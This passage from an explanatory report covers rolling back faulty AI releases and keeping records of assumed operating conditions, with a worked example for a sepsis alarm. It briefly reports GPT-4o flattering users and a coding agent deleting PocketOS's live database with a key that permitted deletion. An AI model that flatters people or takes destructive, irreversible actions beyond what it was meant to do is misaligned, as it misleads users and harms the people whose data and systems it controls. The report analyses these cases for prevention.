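Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades even before anyone understood the fault, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. AWS's *Implement change*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends runbooks, which are procedures written in advance. A runbook for Knight's router could have specified who had the authority to disconnect it and how large an unexplained position would require doing so. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and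 staff generally didn't read such messages.

### What has to go back together

Knight restored its old code but kept sending it the new kind of order. An AI system has at least six parts that can become incompatible in the same way when only some are reverted.

- Weights: the numbers that training produced.
- Prompts: Anthropic found that its instruction to be brief hurt Claude's coding in combination with other prompt changes.
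- Thresholds: a hospital that went back to version 1 of the sepsis alarm but kept a higher threshold chosen for version 2 would miss even more septic patients.
- Serving code: Anthropic removed an old workaround and exposed a bug that it had been hiding.
- Compiler settings: a setting that is on by default allowed the rounding mismatch in Claude's choice of tokens.
- Data feeds: Cloudflare's proxy failed because its feature file had changed.

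If each of the six parts has an old and a new version, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The team has probably tested two of them, all old and all new. Reverting a single part produces one of the other 62, which may work but probably hasn't been tested. Giving the whole set one version number and restoring all of it is safer. The team then loses the good changes along with the bad one, which is a reason to keep releases small.

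OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt also created a new combination, because it paired new instructions with the faulty weights. It was a reasonable stopgap, since a full rollback was going to take much longer.

Stored data are a bigger obstacle, because the new version may have written files that the old one can't read. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason that Amazon's teams can't roll back. Its solution is to split the change into two releases. Engineers could do this when changing the format of the notes a chatbot keeps about its users.

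| Version | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Versions it can safely return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | |
| 2 | Old and new | Old | 1 |
| 3 | Old and new | New | 2 |

Going from version 3 straight back to version 1 would still fail, because version 1 can't read the new notes. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days before the last step, so that engineers can be fairly confident they won't need version 1 again. They also confirm that every server has the intermediate version. A check like that would have found the server that Knight's technician missed.

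### Releasing in stages

A canary release limits the damage from a bad version and makes that version easier to identify. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives all the traffic, 20% of all requests fail, but if it receives only 5%, the overall failure rate is 1% (20% of 5%).

That 1% can be hard to see on a chart of the whole service, so engineers should plot the two versions separately. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because traffic may have changed in the meantime.

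A canary trial has to be large and long enough to include the conditions that cause trouble. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour can miss them. A team that releases 20 times a day has to run shorter trials than one that releases weekly. Google recommends testing one change at a time and comparing perhaps a dozen measures at most. If there are too many strict limits on these measures, good releases fail the trial and engineers start to ignore the results.

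According to Chamley, an architect at Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. The estimate is Waze's own and is for ordinary software, and the benefit for AI may be smaller. For its example web service, Google favours measuring error codes and response times. Those measures would have missed the flattery in GPT-4o and the zero scores from Cloudflare's older proxy.

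After releasing a new version, a team can keep the old one running for a while. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes using two complete environments, one for each version. If something goes wrong within a set period, a single action immediately sends all traffic back to the old version. This is cheap for a small model. The four health systems that adopted Epic's version 2 all kept version 1 running in the background, though they did so for research. A large language model needs far more hardware, and running two full copies could roughly double the cost for that period. Rolling back GPT-4o took about 24 hours, which OpenAI says was to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

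A feature switch turns off one function and leaves the rest of the release in place. It is also faster than a rollback. But engineers have to test the switch itself, as Cloudflare learned when a kill switch caused its December outage. Each switch should also have only one meaning, unlike Knight's flag, which was in effect a switch that the company had reused.

### False rollbacks and late ones

Software can start a rollback automatically when the new version's results differ too much from the old version's. Someone has to decide how large the difference must be and how long it must last. If these thresholds are low, the software will withdraw some good releases, but raising them leaves faulty releases running for longer.

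Suppose a company makes 100 releases a year, five of them faulty, and each needless rollback costs $20,000 in delays and staff time. The last two columns show the total yearly cost for serious faults, which cause $30,000 of damage an hour, and for minor ones, which cause $1,000 an hour.

| Trigger | Needless rollbacks a year | Hours before a faulty release is gone | Cost with serious faults | Cost with minor faults |
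|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20 | 1 | $550,000 | $405,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | $700,000 | $120,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 24 | $3,620,000 | $140,000 |

For serious faults, the sensitive trigger costs the least, even though four out of five of its rollbacks are unnecessary. For minor faults, it costs more than three times as much as the medium trigger. A company could reasonably use a sensitive trigger for crashes and a medium one for small changes in a chatbot's style.

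When a person has to decide, the same reasoning gives a rule. Let p be the probability that the release is faulty, R the cost of a needless rollback, H the damage per hour and t the hours needed to investigate. Rolling back at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, and waiting has an expected cost of pHt. Rolling back is cheaper when:

p > R / (R + Ht)

With the figures for serious faults and a four-hour investigation, the right-hand side is 20,000 / 140,000, or 14%, so the company should roll back even if the release is probably fine. For minor faults, the right-hand side is 83%, so the company should usually investigate first.

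The rule assumes that the rollback works, which it didn't at Knight. Hilton advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do so while the current release is healthy, so that any problem with the rollback appears at a convenient time. AWS rehearses rollbacks in a test environment, where engineers install the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then roll back, with simulated traffic running throughout. An early test environment at Amazon had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side and the tests missed errors that later appeared in the live system.

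### When going back does not help

Michigan had no good version of its sepsis alarm to return to, so it could only switch the alerts off or wait for a better model. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem, because the version it restored was already somewhat sycophantic.

A version that once worked may now be out of date. Cloudflare could safely restore a feature file from earlier the same day, but a file several months old might have missed tactics that bots had adopted since.

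Rolling back can also restore a fault that the new version fixed. When Anthropic withdrew its rewritten sampling code in September 2025, it presumably brought back the rounding mismatch that the rewrite had removed, along with the workaround for it. The rollback was therefore temporary, until the company could release a version without either bug. A rollback can similarly remove a security improvement. If Cloudflare had reversed its database permissions change, it would have lost a useful protection, though ending the outage would have justified a few hours without it.

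Reverting a model leaves its past actions in place, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

Withdrawing a version can also hurt people who depend on it, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. A company can reduce this harm by giving notice, but a dangerous fault may leave no time for that, and the law may require it to withdraw a system even if users object.

A company can revert only the copies it controls. According to its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo could update every affected car because it owns them all. Epic could not do the same with its sepsis model, and many hospitals kept using version 1 for years after version 2 came out. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has even less control. It can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it can't change or delete the copies they already have.

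## What a record of assumed conditions should contain

A team can reverse a failure faster if it has decided in advance what evidence should trigger a rollback and which version to return to. Planning from a list of possible failures would miss any that nobody had thought of. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, suggests that engineers instead write down what has to be true for the system to be safe, then keep checking whether it is still true.

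Checking an assumed condition can help with unanticipated failures because many different faults break the same condition. Suppose a sepsis alarm needs body temperatures in Celsius, and a program checks that nearly all of each day's readings are between 34 and 42. The check would catch a switch to Fahrenheit, a broken feed that sends only zeros, and a bug that swaps temperature with heart rate, even if the engineer who wrote it hadn't thought of any of these faults.

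### Checking assumptions instead of predicting failures

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adapted the idea from a planning method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. In her version, a leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption about safety has failed or is weakening. An assumption can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, as Flight Safety Foundation (2018) also notes in a presentation on aviation.

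Engineers can take shaping actions to keep an assumption true, such as giving a coding agent a key that cannot delete anything. They can also take hedging actions in case it fails, such as keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. Signposts are foreseeable changes that should prompt a review of the assumption, such as a hospital opening a cancer ward. Someone also has to check the assumptions regularly while the system is running, to catch changes that nobody planned.

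Leveson advises engineers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is, because such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing put the risk from lithium-ion batteries on its 787 at one event per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. But almost any assumption could plausibly fail, so the list can grow very long. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the accident. A team with limited time can reasonably start with the assumptions whose failure would do the most harm.

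Knowing that an assumption has failed doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, someone turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, and the plant raised the threshold of its temperature alarm to match, so the alarm no longer warned that the chemical was getting too warm. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's other faults, but the company didn't make sure they were corrected.

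The people who decide also need to see the result. The design of the space shuttle Challenger relied on two rubber seals failing independently. Engineers had disproved this years before the fatal launch, but nobody entered the finding in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

### Assumptions that nobody notices

Leveson accepts that no process will find every critical assumption. The programmer who wrote Cloudflare's database query probably never thought about whether a second database might answer it. Anthropic's engineers knew about the workaround they removed in August 2025, but didn't know it was hiding another bug. Nobody had weighed either risk and decided it was small.

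A team can find some hidden assumptions by going through the places where a failure can start, from input data to the outside world, and asking what must be true of each for the test results to hold. Before changing a component, engineers can ask what else depends on its present behaviour. They can also find conditions to record in other companies' incident reports.

Recording conditions about a component's output also helps. The assumption in Cloudflare's query was obscure, but any engineer could have written that a new feature file should be about as long as the last one. The oversized file would have broken that condition regardless of what made it too long.

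These methods will still miss many conditions. Leveson's examples are accidents explained afterwards, and she notes that warning signs may be recognisable only in hindsight. The closest evidence for AI systems is Wu's audit of a personal assistant, which was much better at preventing repeat failures than at anticipating new kinds. So a team should expect its first record to be incomplete and add a condition after each incident.

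### What existing documents require

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card includes intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, and decision thresholds. It also has a section on factors that affect performance, which covers groups of people, instruments and the environment, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). A hospital could find many of its assumed conditions there.

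*Building Trust* (2024) objects that "intended use" covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. For instance, a card for Epic's sepsis alarm might say the alarm is for adult inpatients but leave out Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour.

Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. A datasheet records how people collected and labelled the data, and any tasks the data don't suit. Hospitals could have learned from a datasheet for the first version of Epic's alarm that the labels came from bills. But a developer usually writes a card or datasheet once, for all customers, so neither is well suited to naming the person at a particular hospital who should watch a condition.

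The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers set out the changes they expect to make in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new marketing application, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, from August 2025. Such a plan suits retraining, because the manufacturer must settle the tests in advance. It helps less when the change happens at the hospital, such as a new disease or a different laboratory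 system.

A US rule also required disclosures about prediction tools in hospitals' medical-records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies this software, finalised the rule in December 2023. It covered models that learn relationships from example data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had to disclose 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes, including its external validation and update schedule, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Healthcare Dive reported that they also had to explain how to use the tool and describe its known risks and inappropriate uses.

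ONC has now withdrawn these requirements, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC abolished 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but it removed the source attributes completely. Developers may still have similar duties under customer contracts, FDA rules or anti-discrimination laws, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out.

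The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a record of assumed conditions. Five of its articles are most relevant to the systems it classes as high-risk.

| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date |
| 13 | Supply instructions that include foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy |
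| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply with the Act |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

The Act therefore connects the conditions of use to monitoring and a response. It doesn't require a separate numerical limit for each condition, so a provider could warn that accuracy may fall if the patients change, but not say how much change is too much.

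These duties have not started, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date would probably apply to a sepsis alarm sold as a medical device.

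### Whether anyone fills them in or reads them

Developers often leave out the parts of a model card that matter most for deployment. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture and how the developer had evaluated it, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards and found that more than half had a section on intended use, but almost none had one on caveats and recommendations.

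Software could fill these gaps without making the cards more useful. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the cards. Its template for intended use includes target users, examples of misuse and suggestions of more suitable models. A language model can write plausible text under each heading, but someone at the hospital would still need to check whether it was true.

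ONC's main argument for withdrawing its rule was that nobody used the disclosures. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), ONC wrote that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening a source attribute since the start of that year. It had estimated that the rule would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, but it now understood that these benefits were not appearing.

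More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's alarm in August 2025, eight months after the disclosures became available, which gives ONC some support. But replacing an alarm takes time. Hospitals also rarely publish anything about which documents their staff read, so the lack of public evidence shows little about whether staff use the disclosures.

In an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, a company founder replies that the disclosures were mainly for purchasing officers and quality committees, who compare products for a whole hospital. This is a good answer to the complaint about busy clinicians, but it doesn't fully answer ONC, which had found no evidence that administrators used the disclosures either.

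The California Department of Justice (2026) also opposed the cut, in a letter that draws on the state's inquiry into bias in hospital software. Many hospitals told the inquiry that they relied on vendors' assurances and had little insight into how the products worked. The inquiry began in 2022, before the rule existed, so these responses show that hospitals lacked information but don't show whether the rule later supplied it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. That rating doesn't show whether they would read the document.

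The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. This is better evidence of demand because the association represents the buyers, though its members don't directly pay developers' compliance costs. The government expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but that estimate covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the disclosures cost.

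The objection to more paperwork applies less to a short list that software checks every day than to a long document that a developer writes once and a buyer may never read. When a condition on the list no longer holds, the software can alert someone who has never read it. The Regulatory Review's article similarly proposes machine-readable disclosures that hospitals can check continuously. A hospital would still need its own measurements, because a vendor's disclosures can be wrong. California's letter mentions a Texas settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products.

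### A record for a sepsis alarm

A useful record has seven fields for each assumption:

- the condition
- why it matters
- how the team measures it
- the limit
- who watches it
- what happens on breach
- the version to fall back to

The example below is for an invented hospital that admits 3,000 patients a month, of whom 120 have sepsis. Its sepsis alarm performs like version 2 of Epic's model at Michigan, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. Each month it therefore flags 72 patients with sepsis and about 490 without, which together make up 19% of all patients.

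| Condition | Why it matters | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and vital signs arrive complete and in the right units | The model gives a normal-looking score for wrong values | Missing values and the median of each input, daily | Twice the usual share missing, or a median outside last year's range |
| Patients resemble those in the hospital's own test of the alarm | The share of correct alarms depends on how common sepsis is | Share of patients flagged, weekly | Below 15% or above 23% |
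| The alarm catches most cases | Staff may relax if no alarm goes off | Share of septic patients flagged, monthly | Below 50% |
| Alerts come before doctors act | A later alert tells them nothing new | Share of correct alerts that precede the first order for antibiotics, fluids or sepsis tests, monthly | Below 50% |
| Staff respond | An ignored alert can't help a patient | Share of alerts answered within 30 minutes, weekly | Below 80% |

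The remaining fields turn a breach into a decision.

| Condition | Who watches | On breach | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | Data engineer on call | Switch alerts off until the feed works | Routine screening by nurses |
| Similar patients | Quality team | Review 100 recent alerts within a week | Same model, with a threshold tested on recent patients |
| Enough cases caught | Quality team | Warn the wards that day and look for the cause | Last version that passed the hospital's test, or screening by nurses |
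| Early alerts | Quality team | Check whether the score depends on doctors' orders | Last version that passed this check, or screening by nurses |
| Staff response | Head nurse | Ask staff why, then test fewer alerts on past records | Last alert settings that staff kept up with |

The limits have to allow for chance. If the alarm still catches 60% of cases, the monthly figure will fall below 50% in about 1% of months, or once in eight years. If the true rate drops to 45%, the chance of a breach in the first month is about 84%. A limit of 58% would be too strict, because chance alone would cause a breach in about one month in three. But the 50% limit is poor at catching small declines. If the rate dropped to 55%, the chance of a breach in any month would be only about 12%, so the hospital should also look at the results for a whole year.

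The monthly figure, like the published studies, can leave out septic patients whom nobody tested or treated, so physicians should also review some records by hand.

For several conditions, the fallback may be to use no model. The fact that version 1 of Epic's alarm is still installed isn't enough reason for the hospital to return to it, because it was less accurate at every site that compared the two versions. Staff also need to practise the screening, or they won't be ready to do it when the alerts are turned off.

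If staff spend five minutes on each of the 562 flagged patients, they spend about 47 hours a month answering alerts. It would be reasonable to spend another ten hours a month keeping a record like this to find out whether the alerts are worth that time.

### Applying the record to the other cases

The table lists a condition that a team could have written for each failure and judges whether checking it would have raised an alarm.

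| Failure | Condition | Would the record have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 of Epic's alarm at Michigan | The alarm catches most cases here | Yes, probably within months |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | The new version is no more sycophantic than the old one | Probably, since tests existed |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Every type of server gives equally good answers | Yes, if Anthropic had tested each type separately |
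| Claude Code's caching bug | The model keeps its recent reasoning | Only with a test that paused for an hour |
| Cloudflare's feature file | A new file is about as long as the last | Yes, before it reached the network |
| Waymo and school buses | Cars wait until the bus retracts its stop arm | Yes, and Waymo's monitoring did record a violation |
| Waymo in the power cut | Remote staff can answer every car promptly | Only if Waymo had tested many requests at once |
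| PocketOS's deleted database | The agent has no key that can delete live data | Only if someone had tested the keys first |

Cloudflare and Waymo already had part of such a record. Cloudflare's newer proxy limited the number of features but had no safe response when that limit was exceeded. Waymo decided on a fix more than five weeks after its monitoring recorded the first violation. A rule to stop driving near school buses after one confirmed violation would have limited the harm sooner. But a company that writes its own record can choose lenient limits, and Waymo might not have adopted such a strict rule, since it later refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving during the hours when school buses run.

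The power cut shows the value of signposts. Waymo introduced its remote checks when its fleet was smaller, and fleet growth doesn't normally breach an operational design domain. A note to repeat a load test whenever the fleet grew by half would have given engineers a reason to re-examine the checks.

At PocketOS, monitoring would have been too slow because the deletion took nine seconds. The condition was already false when the agent started work, so Crane needed to test it beforehand, for example by trying to delete an empty volume with the key. Agents that can take irreversible actions need this kind of test before every new permission.

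A record also can't settle a disagreement about acceptable quality, such as the one over Claude Code's lower effort setting. Anthropic had already accepted the measured loss in quality, so any limit it set would probably have allowed that loss, and users would still have complained.

All the conditions in the table were written with hindsight, so they make the method look better than it would have been at the time. OpenAI could have listed sycophancy in April 2025 because its researchers were already studying it, but anyone at Anthropic would have been much less likely to think of an hour's pause. A fairer trial would have teams write their records before a release and then count how many later failures broke a listed condition.
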